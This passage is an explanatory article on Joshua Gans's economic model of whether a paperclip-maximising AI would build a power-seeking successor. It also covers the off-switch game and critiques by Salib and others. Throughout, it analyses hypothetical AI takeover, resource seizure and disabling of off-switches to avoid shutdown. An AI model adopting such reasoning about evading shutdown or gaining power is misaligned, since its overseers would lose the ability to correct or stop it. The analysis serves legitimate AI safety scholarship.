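# Joshua Gans's "Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence": why a paperclip-making AI might refuse to build a more powerful successor

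## The paper and its model of an AI takeover

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto asks whether an AI far more intelligent than any human would seize all the world's resources if its only goal were to make paperclips. He argues that it may not. To gain enough power, it would have to switch on a second, stronger AI, which it could control no better than humans could control the first. Foreseeing this, it would leave the second AI off and trade for resources instead.

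### Paperclips and the control problem

The paperclip example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which argued that a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field, need not share human motives. Its only goal could be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If its programmers gave it that goal by mistake, it might turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Even without malice, it would have a reason to take the metal, land and energy that humans hold, and to defend itself against them, because they might try to switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips. Gans calls this outcome the paperclip apocalypse. Bostrom returned to the example in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where the AI starts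 out managing a factory.

Bostrom's wider subject is the control problem, which is how to keep an AI from acting against the interests of whoever switches it on when the AI is the more powerful of the two. Its builders could try to limit what it can do or shape its goals. Gans accepts that nobody had found a way to do either that would reliably work on a superintelligence. An AI that must keep existing to make paperclips would look for a way around any restraint a less intelligent designer had devised.

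Economists call a milder form of this difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a company's shareholders, delegates work to an agent, such as a manager, whose goals differ from theirs. Bonuses and monitoring reduce the conflict but don't eliminate it. That is tolerable when the worst outcome is a badly run company, but Gans points out that imperfect tools cannot rule out a catastrophe. The only sure protection against a powerful AI is never to switch it on. In *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), the blog post announcing the paper, Gans assumed that somebody would switch one on anyway, which left the question of what the AI would then choose to do.

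The fear of a takeover also depends on the AI becoming much more capable. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Bostrom expected it to come from better hardware and from changes that the AI makes to its own source code. Gans describes it in an economist's terms, as an AI building its own replacement, which it is willing to do as long as the replacement makes paperclips more efficiently. His argument depends on treating self-improvement as the building of another AI.

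### Publication history

Gans posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in November 2017. He announced it that month on the blog Digitopoly, where he called the argument preliminary and nowhere near peer review. The US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued the paper as Working Paper 24352 in February 2018. In June 2018 he summarised it for general readers in *AI and the paperclip problem*, a column for VoxEU, the policy site of the Centre for Economic Policy Research. In it he warns that humans who build AIs to gain power may be a greater threat than the paperclip maker. The journal *AI & SOCIETY* published the paper in 2026, in volume 41, issue 4, pages 3057–3066. The propositions and formulas below come from the 2018 working paper.

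### The jungle economy

Gans uses a model from *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which agents get things by taking them rather than by trading, as most economic models assume. The jungle economy ranks all agents by strength, everyone knows the ranking, and a stronger agent can take anything that a weaker agent has. Piccione and Rubinstein count charm, persuasion, and the seniority that secures a good space in the office parking lot as kinds of strength. The jungle is in equilibrium when no agent wants anything that it could still take, either from a weaker agent or from the goods that nobody holds. In one of their examples, several people each want one house. The strongest takes the house she likes best, the next strongest takes her favorite of the rest, and so on, until the weakest gets whatever is left.

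Piccione and Rubinstein deliberately do not explain where strength comes from. They also assume that agents lose nothing by using it and cannot form coalitions. Gans starts from the same simplifications, and the ban on coalitions matters most for his subject. Because of it, the AI only has to be stronger than the strongest single human, not an army or a state whose members act together. This probably makes a takeover easier in the model than in reality. That is not a serious drawback for Gans, who wants to grant the pessimists their premises and see whether their conclusion follows.

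Gans also needed to change Piccione and Rubinstein's definition of equilibrium, in which an agent considers taking from only one weaker agent at a time. Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017), in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*, showed that this can give odd results. If one weak agent holds a left shoe and another holds the right, a strong agent with no use for a single shoe takes neither. Their version lets the strong agent take from any number of weaker ones at once. It also lets agents begin with their own holdings, whereas the original model begins with one common pile. Both features suit an AI that confronts a whole population of owners.

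Gans places humans on a continuous scale of strength, s, from 0 (weakest) to 1 (strongest). A function f(s) gives the holdings of the human at strength s, so the area under f between two points on the scale is the total owned by people in that range. Everyone's holdings, plus anything unowned, add up to X. He then adds a single AI to this economy, which starts with nothing and turns resources into paperclips.

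His Proposition 1 restates the paperclip apocalypse in these terms. The AI takes everything, and no other equilibrium is possible, if two conditions hold:

- The AI is stronger than every human, so that its strength exceeds 1.
- The AI would still gain from more resources even when it had them all. In symbols, ∂π(X; θ)/∂x > 0, where π is the AI's payoff, x is the quantity of resources it holds and θ is its production technology.

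Gans omits the proof because he considers it trivial. As long as any human holds anything, the AI can take it and will be better off. This requires only that humans be weaker than the AI, not that they be helpless.

Piccione and Rubinstein avoided this case by limiting what each agent can consume, because without a limit the strongest agent gets everything and the equilibrium is "uninteresting". The limit is reasonable for humans, who can eat and use only so much. A paperclip maximiser has no such limit, and this is the case that alarmed Bostrom. Gans's humans seem to need a limit as well, although he does not impose one. If they all wanted as much as they could get, the strongest human would already have taken everything from the others, and there would be no spread of holdings f(s) for the AI to work through.

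Giving the AI a limit too, by asking for a million paperclips and no more, might not make it stop. Gans repeats Bostrom's argument that an AI that reasons in probabilities can never be quite certain its count is right. It may keep making paperclips to be safe or, if it must produce exactly a million, build more and more computing power to check the count. The checking alone could use up all resources.

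A more mundane reason the AI might leave most of the world alone is that most of it is no use for making paperclips. Paperclips take certain metals and some machinery. With today's technology, once the AI had enough of those, further resources would add nothing to its payoff. Gans replies that the AI can invest in research. If it spends an amount θ on technology, it can use r(θ) resources in total, with returns that diminish as θ grows. It keeps investing until the last unit spent makes only one more unit usable, r′(θ) = 1, or until it can use everything there is. One of his examples is a process for converting wood products into metal suitable for paperclips, which would make forests worth taking.

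### The price of power

Proposition 1 starts with an AI that is already stronger than everyone. Gans thinks this leaves out how the AI became so strong. A newly built AI can learn about paperclips, but it has no special means of taking things from people or stopping people from taking things from it, so its strength is 0. It has to acquire power, by methods that range from clever trading to violence, and this uses up resources. Gans writes c(y) for the resources needed to reach strength y, and assumes that each further increase in strength takes at least as many resources as the one before.

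This addition goes beyond the original jungle, where strength is simply given. The AI does not value power for its own sake, but at strength y it can take everything that weaker humans hold. What it has left for paperclips is the total it seizes minus the cost of its power, and it chooses y to make this as large as possible:

∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

A slight increase in y brings in f(y), the holdings of the next human up the scale, and costs c′(y), the price of the extra strength. So the AI keeps climbing as long as the next human's holdings are worth more than the strength it needs to take them. Proposition 2 gives two conditions, either of which is enough to carry it to y = 1, where it has everything:

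- The net gain from extra strength never rises as the AI climbs, and it is still positive when the AI reaches the strongest human. In symbols, f′(s) ≤ c″(s) for all s, and f(1) > c′(1).
- The net gain from extra strength is positive at every point on the scale: f(s) > c′(s) for all s.

The two conditions overlap more than Gans's "or" suggests. If the gain never rises as you move up the scale and is still positive at the top, it is positive everywhere on the scale, so every case that meets the condition with f(1) also meets the condition that covers the whole scale. The narrower condition is more convenient when the gains are known to shrink steadily, because only the strongest human needs to be checked.

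A numerical example shows how much the outcome depends on the cost of gaining power. Suppose humans at every level of strength hold the same amount, f(s) = 1, so their holdings total 1. Compare a cost of c(y) = y²/4 with one four times as high, c(y) = y².

| Strength y | Seized from humans | Cost if c(y) = y²/4 | Kept | Cost if c(y) = y² | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
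| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On the cheap route, the AI goes to y = 1. It takes everything, spends 0.25 on power and keeps 0.75 for paperclips. On the expensive route, it stops at y = 0.5, where the next human's holdings are worth exactly what it would cost to take them. The weaker half of humanity loses everything, the stronger half keeps its holdings, and the AI ends up with 0.25. Continuing to y = 1 would use up everything it seized. The AI has the same goal and intelligence in both cases. If reaching y costs ky², the AI takes everything whenever k is one half or less.

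The distribution of wealth also matters, because the AI has more to gain near the top of the strength range if the strongest humans are also the richest. With f(s) = 2s, so that holdings rise in proportion to strength and still add up to 1, a cost of 0.9y² does not stop the AI, whereas with equal holdings the same cost would stop it at a strength of about 0.56.

The halfway outcome is also less stable than Gans's calculation suggests. An AI of strength 0.5 is weaker than half of humanity, and under the rules of the jungle any of those people could take its 0.25. Gans does not count this risk when he works out the AI's best choice of y. The AI can safely stop there if the stronger humans already have all they want. Otherwise, it has a reason to keep gaining strength for protection, if it has the resources, even after the extra plunder no longer covers the resources used to get it. Gans does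 say later in the paper that the AI would want power to protect itself as well as to obtain resources. He explains Proposition 2 by saying that the apocalypse happens because the AI spends enough to become the most powerful agent, not because it spends everything on paperclips.

### Starting from nothing

Proposition 2 treats the climb to power as a single purchase, with the bill settled at the end. In practice the AI would have to pay for each increase in strength before it could profit from it, and the only resources it has are those it has already taken from weaker humans. Gans therefore adds a further condition. At every strength y on the way up, what the AI has seized so far must exceed the cost of the next step:

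∫₀ʸ f(s) ds > c(y + dy)

Once the AI has started gaining strength, the low-cost route in the example easily meets this condition. At strength 0.5, the AI has seized 0.5 and needs only 0.09 to reach 0.6. But an AI of strength 0 has seized nothing, so it can't cover any cost. Gans concludes that c(0) must be 0, so that the AI can take from the weakest human at no cost. If that holds, the cost rises smoothly, and extra strength is worth its cost at every point on the scale, the AI can use what it seizes to reach maximum strength.

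Adding a fixed starting cost of 0.01 to the cheap route shows why this is a separate requirement. A complete takeover would still be well worth it, leaving the AI with 0.74, and both conditions of Proposition 2 would still hold, because they concern only the cost of additional strength. But the AI does not have the 0.01, so it never starts. Strictly speaking, even c(0) = 0 is not enough. On the cheap route, a first step to strength 0.01 costs 0.000025, which is still more than the AI owns. The formula avoids this problem only if the first step is infinitely small, so a real AI would need a gift, a loan or a wage to begin.

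That seems a modest requirement. Gans notes that philosophers usually explain how the AI gets started by supposing that it can persuade humans or trade services with them. Bostrom suggested that even a superintelligence on an isolated computer, with only a text channel, might persuade its keepers to release it. In his later version of the story, the AI manages a factory from its first day.

The start would be a more serious obstacle if each further unit of power cost less as the AI grew stronger. Recursive self-improvement might well have that effect, since each improvement makes the next one easier, but Gans assumes the reverse. Suppose holdings are again equal and a strength of y costs 0.75√y. A complete takeover gives the AI a net gain of 0.25, so it is worth doing. But until the AI passes a strength of about 0.56, its power costs more than it has seized. At the worst point it is short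 by about 0.14, or one-seventh of everything humans own. A small loan would not cover that shortfall, so the AI would need a very rich backer or a great deal of honest trade.

All these calculations assume that the AI uses resources to acquire strength and owns that strength immediately. Gans then drops that assumption. If the AI can gain strength only by switching on another AI that specialises in gaining it, the strength belongs to the other AI. Proposition 3 states that the paperclip AI will then decline to switch it on.

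## Why the AI declines to build a power-seeking successor

Whether new strength belongs to the paperclip AI or to some other AI depends on how AIs improve themselves. Gans settles this with two assumptions:

- A1: An AI can improve itself only by employing one or more other AIs with targeted goals.
- A2: Gaining power requires power accumulation capabilities.

Under these assumptions, to gain strength, a paperclip AI has to build and switch on a second AI whose only goal is to gain power, which Gans calls a power accumulation AI. This second AI might attack buildings, pull them down and convert them into metal. To improve its technology, the paperclip AI can switch on a research AI, which looks for new ways to turn resources into paperclips, such as learning to turn wood into suitable metal.

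Gans bases A1 on the advantage of specialisation, an idea he credits to Charles Babbage, who applied the division of labour to mental work in 1832. He also cites the economists Herbert Simon and Joel Sobel on why it helps to split a mental task into parts and give each part to an independent system with a clear subgoal. A paperclip AI could itself study how to take things from people, but Gans expects a specialist to learn faster and become better at it.

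This supports a weaker claim than A1. If a specialist is merely faster, the paperclip AI can still gain power slowly by itself. It would own the strength it gained, and under Proposition 2 it could eventually take everything. Gans acknowledges that he treats the better path as the only path. His argument depends on this assumption, because a patient AI with no rivals might lose little by going slowly.

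### Three conditions for a control problem

Gans calls whoever decides whether to switch on an AI the initial agent. It can be a human or another AI. The initial agent has a control problem when three conditions hold together:

1. The AI and the initial agent have different interests.
2. The AI wants more resources than the total held by everyone at or below the initial agent's strength. In symbols, arg max π_A(x_A) > ∫₀ˢ f(s) ds, where s is the initial agent's strength.
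3. The AI is stronger than the initial agent.

An initial agent that switches on such an AI loses everything it has.

The second condition is the least obvious. Suppose that humans at every level of strength hold equal resources, totaling 1, and that the initial agent, the person who switched on the AI, has strength 0.5. Together, the people weaker than the initial agent hold 0.5. If the AI takes from the weakest people first, it will reach the initial agent only if it wants more than 0.5. If the initial agent has strength 0, nobody is weaker, so an AI that wants any resources at all will take from that person.

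A human who switches on a superintelligent paperclip maximiser meets the first two conditions immediately, and the third once the AI has gained enough power. If the human kept an off-switch as a safeguard, the AI would try to disable it, because it would make no paperclips while switched off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that would leave its off switch working. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a particular human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose an action and give the human a chance to switch it off. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting without permission is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Proposing the action first is worth 6, because a rational human will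 allow it only when it is good for her. The robot keeps the switch working because her decision gives it information about its own goal.

That benefit shrinks as the robot becomes surer of what she wants. If it is certain and expects her to make mistakes, it does better to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool turn it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes, however, that a very uncertain robot would defer so readily that it would be too inefficient to be useful.

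Gans does not count this as a solution to the control problem. The robot accepts the switch because it wants what the human wants, so the first condition does not hold and there is no control problem to solve. The paperclip AI has a conflict of interest with its human, and it learns nothing about making more paperclips from her decision to press the switch. Gans's reading is fair, but the toddler example shows that shared interests alone are not enough to make an AI accept an off-switch.

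In *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, Gans imagines that the paperclip AI builds a "Terminator AI" to seize resources and holds its off-switch. The Terminator AI might be more intelligent than the paperclip AI, and it would have the same reason to get rid of the switch.

### The proof of Proposition 3

Proposition 3 states that, under A1 and A2, no AI will switch on a power accumulation AI unless it is one itself. Gans's proof has four steps:

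1. The paperclip AI has strength 0.
2. The power accumulation AI values only power, so it spends everything it gets on gaining more.
3. It returns nothing to the paperclip AI, which is too weak to take anything back. Forcing it to hand over whatever it did not spend on power would make no difference, because it would have nothing left over.
4. The paperclip AI therefore makes no paperclips if it switches on the power accumulation AI, and some paperclips if it does not. It leaves the other AI off.

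The earlier numerical example shows how much the second step matters. When reaching strength y takes y² in resources, a paperclip maximiser that owned its own strength would stop at 0.5, but a power maximiser continues to 1 and uses everything it has seized. If strength takes only a quarter of those resources, the power maximiser still has 0.75 left when it passes the strongest human, which it uses to reach 2. The power maximiser therefore becomes stronger when strength takes fewer resources, but the paperclip maximiser gains nothing.

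Superintelligence makes the AI safer in Gans's argument, whereas in Bostrom's it is the source of the danger. Gans's argument requires the paperclip AI to understand how it could improve itself and everything that would follow. An AI that could build a power accumulation AI but not foresee the result might switch it on by mistake, and Proposition 3 does not rule this out.

The paperclip AI has a control problem as soon as its successor can take what the paperclip AI holds. Because the paperclip AI has no strength, any successor with a little power can do that, even one that never becomes a threat to most humans. Gans points out that the proof therefore does not depend on the conditions of Proposition 2, under which gaining power takes few enough resources for an AI to take everything.

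Gans also extends the result to initial agents that have some strength. If the conditions of Proposition 2 hold, a power accumulation AI will overtake everyone, so even a strong initial agent will lose its resources and should leave the AI off. Since a paperclip apocalypse requires the same conditions, Gans concludes that it will not happen in the circumstances that seemed to make it possible.

### Why research AIs are different

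The paperclip AI will still switch on research AIs. A research AI has its own goal and could always use a larger budget, so it meets the first two conditions for a control problem. It does not meet the third, because its strength is 0, like the paperclip AI's, and it cannot take anything from the AI that built it. The paperclip AI decides how much to give it and can stop giving.

A research AI might instead try to obtain more resources by switching on a power accumulation AI. Gans rules this out because Proposition 3 applies to the research AI as well as the paperclip AI. The research AI would lose its research budget to the AI it switched on. The paperclip AI can foresee this, so it can safely employ research AIs.

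Self-regulation therefore limits the AI's power but not its technology. Its researchers may find ways for it to use more and more of the world's resources, but it still cannot seize them.

### Trade and property

Gans concludes that such an AI would get all its resources through voluntary trade, and that its existence could not make humans worse off, because they would trade with it only when they wanted to. He also concludes that anyone who switched on a paperclip AI would know that it could be kept under control.

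Gans also connects the result to proposals that AIs should not be allowed to own property. It had been unclear how anyone could enforce such a rule against a superintelligence, but he suggests it might be self-enforcing, because AIs may gain more from the protection of property rights than from getting around them. This reasoning seems to better support a rule that AIs and people respect each other's property. An AI that lives by trade needs to keep the metal it buys, and a ban on owning property would take away that protection. It also has more reason to respect other people's property if they respect its own.

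### Where the "some" paperclips come from

The proof compares zero paperclips with a positive number, but Gans does not explain how a powerless AI could make any. In his model it starts with no resources and no strength, so almost any human could take whatever it acquired. Unowned resources would not help for long, because stronger agents could take those too. If the AI can make no paperclips either way, it loses nothing by switching on a power accumulation AI, and the proof fails.

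One way to repair this would be to assume that humans can use only so much metal, as in Piccione and Rubinstein's model, so the AI could use the rest. Another possibility is that the AI may not need to own anything. It wants paperclips to exist, so it would get what it wants if a factory owner supplied the wire and sold the finished paperclips.

Gans's own answer, voluntary trade, requires him to go outside the jungle model. As Rubinstein notes in his closing comments on the model, goods in a market come with ownership rights. The jungle has no such rights, so somebody has to stop stronger people from taking the AI's metal. In practice that means police and courts, which are the kind of coalition the model excludes. The AI's caution therefore depends on protection from outside the model. The AI has a business to lose if that protection is good, but very little to lose if its owner plans to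 scrap it next week.

### Research that confers power

A2 assumes that research is separate from power, but real discoveries may not fit neatly into one or the other. Gans's own examples of the two are similar. Turning a building into metal is a materials problem, and whether it counts as research or as an attack depends on who owns the building and whether they agreed. He also counts innovative ways of trading as methods of gaining power, yet the self-regulating AI is supposed to rely on trade. A cheap new source of energy, or a better understanding of how people make decisions, could help the AI both make paperclips and gain power.

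The outcome depends on which AI gains the new power. If the research AI gains it, the paperclip AI faces a control problem with its own researcher. A far-sighted paperclip AI would refuse to employ researchers in dangerous fields, and Gans's conclusion would still hold in a stricter form. But the researcher might instead report its findings to the paperclip AI, which would become stronger without creating a rival. This is the situation in Proposition 2, where an AI that owns its strength may take everything. The second case is more worrying because an ordinary research report could cause it.

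### Trade with a very large buyer

Voluntary trade benefits the people who take part in it, but it can hurt others by changing prices. Piccione and Rubinstein illustrate this with a chief who owns several houses and wants only gold, and as many merchants as there are houses, who have gold and want one house each. They call gold "the mirror image of strength" because the merchants get their houses in order of wealth, just as people in the jungle get theirs in order of strength.

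Now suppose that a paperclip AI richer than any merchant joins the market, wants a house for its metal, and outbids everyone. Some merchants have to accept a house they like less, and one gets no house, even though nobody has robbed him and the chief sold willingly. If the AI had enough gold and no limit on how many houses it wanted, it would buy them all.

Humans as a group can still gain from such a buyer. Suppose a town produces 100 tonnes of steel a year and its residents will buy 200 − p tonnes at a price of p dollars a tonne. The price settles at $100. If an AI then buys 40 tonnes, the price rises to $140 and the residents buy only 60. The sellers receive an extra $4,000. The value of the steel to its human buyers, beyond what they pay for it, falls from $5,000 to $1,800, a loss of $3,200. If the AI's money buys things that people want, the town is $800 better off. But a resident who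 buys steel and has none to sell is worse off unless the sellers compensate him. Gans's claim that humans cannot be made worse off is therefore too strong if it means every human.

### Humans who build power-seeking AIs on purpose

Proposition 3 covers only AIs whose goal is something other than power. A human who wants power can build a power accumulation AI directly, so there is no paperclip AI to refuse. Gans warns about this case in *AI and the paperclip problem*, where he discusses people who create AIs to gain power.

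By Gans's reasoning, a person who builds a power-seeking AI would usually be making a mistake. The AI would want power for itself and would soon be stronger than its builder, who would lose everything along with everyone else. A human who thought as carefully as the paperclip AI would not turn it on. But people may overestimate their control, or build the AI because they fear that a rival will do so first. If the AI does obey its builder, Gans's first condition fails and the builder has no control problem, but everyone else faces a person with the power of a superintelligence.

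In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, Gans (2025) concludes that funders who care about more than profit could not limit the harm from AGI by backing a safe version. Their organisation could reduce the use of for-profit firms' unrestricted products only by competing with them after release, which would be prohibitively expensive, so it would not stop those firms from developing AGI first.

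## Objections: could the AI trust a successor, or afford the risk?

Few people have debated Gans's argument in print. In June 2026 the economics index EconPapers listed three citations of his working paper. IDEAS, a related index, shows only two works that cite it: a policy paper Gans co-wrote, which appears in several versions, and a 2022 study of US wages and employment.

Both indexes cover economics, so they miss the paper's most careful reader, the law professor Peter Salib. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he calls Gans's paper excellent in a footnote and adds that no other academic paper before his own had formally studied whether an AI able to improve itself would have a reason to. He suspects that Gans's paper started no debate because it relies on two strong assumptions. The first is Gans's A1, the need for specialist AIs. The second is that an AI cannot solve the alignment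 problem, so it cannot make those specialists pursue its own goals.

Salib cites a year-end review of 2017's AI safety papers for the view that both assumptions are highly debatable, but the reviewer disputed only the need for specialists. The other idea was that humans might build an AI intelligent enough to see that it could not improve itself safely, and progress would stop there. The reviewer found this interesting but warned against relying on it.

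### Giving the successor the same goal

A successor that specializes in one skill doesn't necessarily need a different goal. The paperclip AI might build one successor that is good at chemistry and another that is good at seizing buildings, and give both the goal of making paperclips. The second would gather power only as long as doing so led to more paperclips, and would use the rest of its resources to make them.

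Early readers raised this objection online. One added that the AI has an advantage over its human makers because its goal already exists as code, so it could just copy that goal into a successor. Humans would first have to turn their moral values into code.

In the 2018 working paper, Gans considers a similar possibility under the heading "Contractible rewards". A contract can reward only what the parties can specify. Humans cannot fully specify what they want, so they cannot program it into an AI as its reward. Gans asks whether a paperclip AI could do better with its own successor. It might tell the successor to gain enough power to seize resources, hand them over and then stop. Or the successor could teach the paperclip AI how to seize resources for itself.

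Gans doubts that the successor would switch itself off after delivering the resources, even though it would have no further purpose. It couldn't be certain that nobody would need it again, and it couldn't switch itself back on, so it would stay on. It also couldn't be certain that it had enough power, so it would gather more, using resources that the paperclip AI wanted for paperclips. The two AIs would then have different interests, and the successor would be stronger.

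An outside judge could tell the successor that its job was done. Gans notes that this might work if an AI trusted the judge completely, but that the problem could return if the AI lacked that trust and was more powerful than the judge. Here the obvious judge is the paperclip AI. The successor has good reason to distrust it, because the paperclip AI would like the successor to switch off as soon as it has handed everything over, whether or not its job is finished.

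How widely this reply applies depends on what the successor wants. Suppose it has seized 100 tonnes of metal and has orders to deliver at least 40, but there is a 1% chance that somebody will take all the metal first. By using 50 tonnes to gain more power, the successor can reduce that chance to 0.1%. If it cares only about carrying out its orders, it will do this, because its chance of success rises from 99% to 99.9%. But if it wants as much metal as possible for paperclips, it will keep all 100 tonnes, because that leaves it with 99 tonnes on average instead of about 50.

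Gans's reply therefore holds for a successor that has an assignment to complete, but not for one that fully shares the paperclip AI's goal. That successor would also be uncertain, but it would devote no more resources to safety than the paperclip AI would in its place. The two would have the same interests, so by Gans's definition there would be no control problem between them.

It may be hard to build such a successor. Another early reader replied that an AI's code for its goal may not be in a separate module that the AI could remove and reuse. This difficulty is serious for AIs that people train rather than program by hand because, as Salib notes, the goals they learn are scattered across billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The difficulty is smaller for the AI in Bostrom's original story, whose programmers gave it the goal directly.

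An AI that could not find its goal could still copy itself whole. The copies would start with the same goal, but each would be no stronger than the original. Agents in the model's jungle economy cannot form coalitions, so a million copies of strength 0 would still have strength 0. Outside the model, a million copies working together might be very powerful, and the paperclip AI could create them without redesigning anything. But it would have to trust them to keep cooperating as they did different tasks and learned different things.

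A successor with exactly the same goal can still be a rival. If each AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible itself, each has a reason to take the other's metal, as Salib also argues. Gans's formulas fit this case. The payoff π_A(x_A) depends on the resources that the AI itself holds, so a stronger copy with the same formula would take everything from it. But an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible to exist, whoever made them, would not mind losing its metal to a better paperclip maker.

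Gans concludes that the control problem is as salient for an AI as for a human. He also writes that the idea of an AI having some control advantage over another AI is hard to dismiss, which fits oddly with the rest of the discussion. Even a slight advantage could matter a great deal to an AI willing to gamble.

### A small chance of an enormous number of paperclips

The proof of Proposition 3 treats the successor's disloyalty as certain. Suppose instead that the successor has a probability p of being loyal. Left alone, the paperclip AI would run a factory that safely makes a million paperclips, or 10⁶. A loyal successor would make 10²⁰, and a disloyal one would make none. An AI that values every paperclip equally will switch the successor on if

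p × 10²⁰ > 10⁶

This is true whenever p is greater than 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 100 trillion.

An AI might instead value each extra paperclip less as the total grows. If x paperclips give it a utility of ln(1 + x), the safe factory is worth about 13.8 and a loyal successor about 46.1. It will then gamble only if p is greater than about 0.3. Other formulas give very different thresholds:

| Utility of x paperclips | Value of safe factory | Value of loyal successor | AI gambles if p exceeds |
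|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10⁶ | 10²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| √x | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ |
| ln(1 + x) | 13.8 | 46.1 | 0.30 |
| x/(x + 10⁶) | 0.50 | almost 1 | 0.50 |
| x/(x + 1,000) | 0.999 | almost 1 | 0.999 |

In the last two rows, utility can never exceed 1. The AI in the bottom row already gets a utility close to 1 from the factory, so it has very little to gain from a successor, however many paperclips the successor could make. If a loyal successor could make 10⁴⁰ paperclips, the threshold in the top row would fall to 10⁻³⁴ and the logarithmic one to 0.15, but the bottom one would stay at 0.999.

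Gans's model does not specify the AI's attitude to risk. It requires only that the AI's payoff does not fall as it gets more resources, and all five formulas can satisfy that. When outcomes are certain, all five AIs make the same choices, because each prefers a million paperclips to none and 10²⁰ to a million. They choose differently only when they must weigh a large gain against the chance of losing everything.

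Bostrom's AI, whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, most naturally belongs in the top row. This is awkward for Gans's argument, because the AI that most worried the pessimists is also the one most willing to take risks.

In *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, Gans wrote that the paperclip AI must be "100 percent certain" that it can overcome the control problem, or it will fear that improving itself in the wrong way could destroy it. That is true of an AI that refuses any risk of ending up with nothing. The AI in the top row would go ahead unless it were almost certain to fail.

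Gans also can't easily assume that p is zero. His argument about contractible rewards depends on a successor that can't rule out being needed again. By the same reasoning, the paperclip AI can't rule out that its successor will be loyal. If it thinks the chance of loyalty is one in a billion, that is still 100,000 times the chance it needs in the top row.

A real AI might not reason like this. If it acted on such tiny chances, anyone could take its factory by promising it 10³⁰ paperclips in return, because it could never be certain the promise was false. Its designers might prevent this by limiting its utility, which would move it towards the bottom of the table. But they would have to foresee the problem, and the designers in Bostrom's example chose a goal carelessly.

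The early reader who suggested copying the goal also noted that humans have a reason for caution that the paperclip AI lacks. Someone who thinks she may have solved alignment, but isn't sure, can ask other people for help or wait for somebody else to finish, because most people have roughly similar values. The paperclip AI knows of no other AI with its goal, so if it doesn't build a superintelligence that makes paperclips, nobody else will. The reader therefore expected it to try even if it would probably fail and might, by getting the goal slightly wrong, create a superintelligence that makes staples.

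The AI could still improve its chances by waiting. Gans allows it to employ research AIs, which it could ask to find a way to make a successor loyal. Suppose p is 1% today, and ten years of research would raise it to 50%. If the delay loses few paperclips, even the AI that values every paperclip equally should wait, as long as it has more than a 2% chance of still being switched on by then. If the chance is lower, it should gamble now. Waiting would only postpone the danger, though it would give humans time to notice what the research was for.

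The value of p matters much less to humans than to the AI. If the successor becomes strong enough to take everything, humans lose their resources whether it uses them for paperclips or for something else. Their safety depends on the paperclip AI choosing not to build the successor, so a correct prediction that the successor will be loyal does not protect them.

### An AI that improves itself

The argument so far assumes that the paperclip AI needs a separate successor to gain power, because an AI that learns and improves itself becomes a different entity. Gans contrasts this with what he calls an integrated AI, whose goals can evolve as it learns but which can still commit itself to its original goals. An integrated AI would own any strength it gained, so the takeover in Proposition 2 would be possible again.

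Gans concedes that his paper cannot settle whether its fundamental assumption is true, namely that an AI cannot commit the AI it becomes to its original goals. He thinks AI researchers and philosophers need to focus on that question to judge how likely a paperclip apocalypse is. He describes his result as a set of conditions that may give some assurance if they hold, rather than as a call for complacency.

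In *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, Gans suggests that even an AI that needed no separate successor might hesitate to develop the ability to seize resources, because doing so might change its goals without its realising. The formal model does not describe this danger, because an AI that changes its own goals keeps its resources, though it may stop using them to make paperclips. To fit this into the model, he would have to treat the AI before and after the change as two agents with different interests.

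The decision then becomes another gamble, in which p is the chance that the AI's goal survives. Suppose the AI needs 1,000 small improvements to become powerful enough for a takeover, and each has a 99.9% chance of preserving its goal. The chance that the goal survives all of them is about 37%. With the same payoffs as before, both the AI that values every paperclip equally and the one with logarithmic utility would accept that gamble. If each improvement has only a 99% chance of preserving the goal, the overall chance falls to about 0.004%, and the logarithmic AI would refuse, though the other would still go ahead.

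The AI could reduce the risk by testing its goals after each step and restoring an earlier version if they had changed. But the AI running the test would be the one whose goals might have changed, so it might refuse to restore the earlier version. It would be safer to keep an unaltered copy in charge of the test. As the improved version became more capable, though, the copy would find it harder to check and would face the same control problem as any other agent that builds a stronger AI.

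The paperclip AI can't avoid the risk by refusing to change at all, because it couldn't run a factory or use its research AIs' findings without learning. It must therefore be able to learn some things and still want paperclips. Gans's argument holds only if learning to gain power differs from this ordinary learning. That difference is hard to defend, because skills such as bargaining or finding weaknesses in software seem to be learned in much the same way as any others. If the AI can acquire them without losing its goal, it can become more powerful without switching on a successor.

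## Salib's broader version and the evidence from AI development

If an AI can learn to gain power by itself, Gans's model no longer gives it a reason to hold back, but Salib's argument still might. Salib drops Gans's assumption A1, that an AI can improve itself only by employing specialists. He argues that an AI has reason to fear almost any large improvement, including retraining itself. He circulated a draft in 2023, and Lawfare, a US legal publication, published the paper in May 2024.

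Salib argues that none of the usual reasons for fearing a highly capable AI depends on its builder being human. In Salib's example, a paperclip AI builds a stronger AI to collect the world's steel, and recognises its mistake when the steel AI starts taking apart the paperclip AI's hardware.

### Bending and casting

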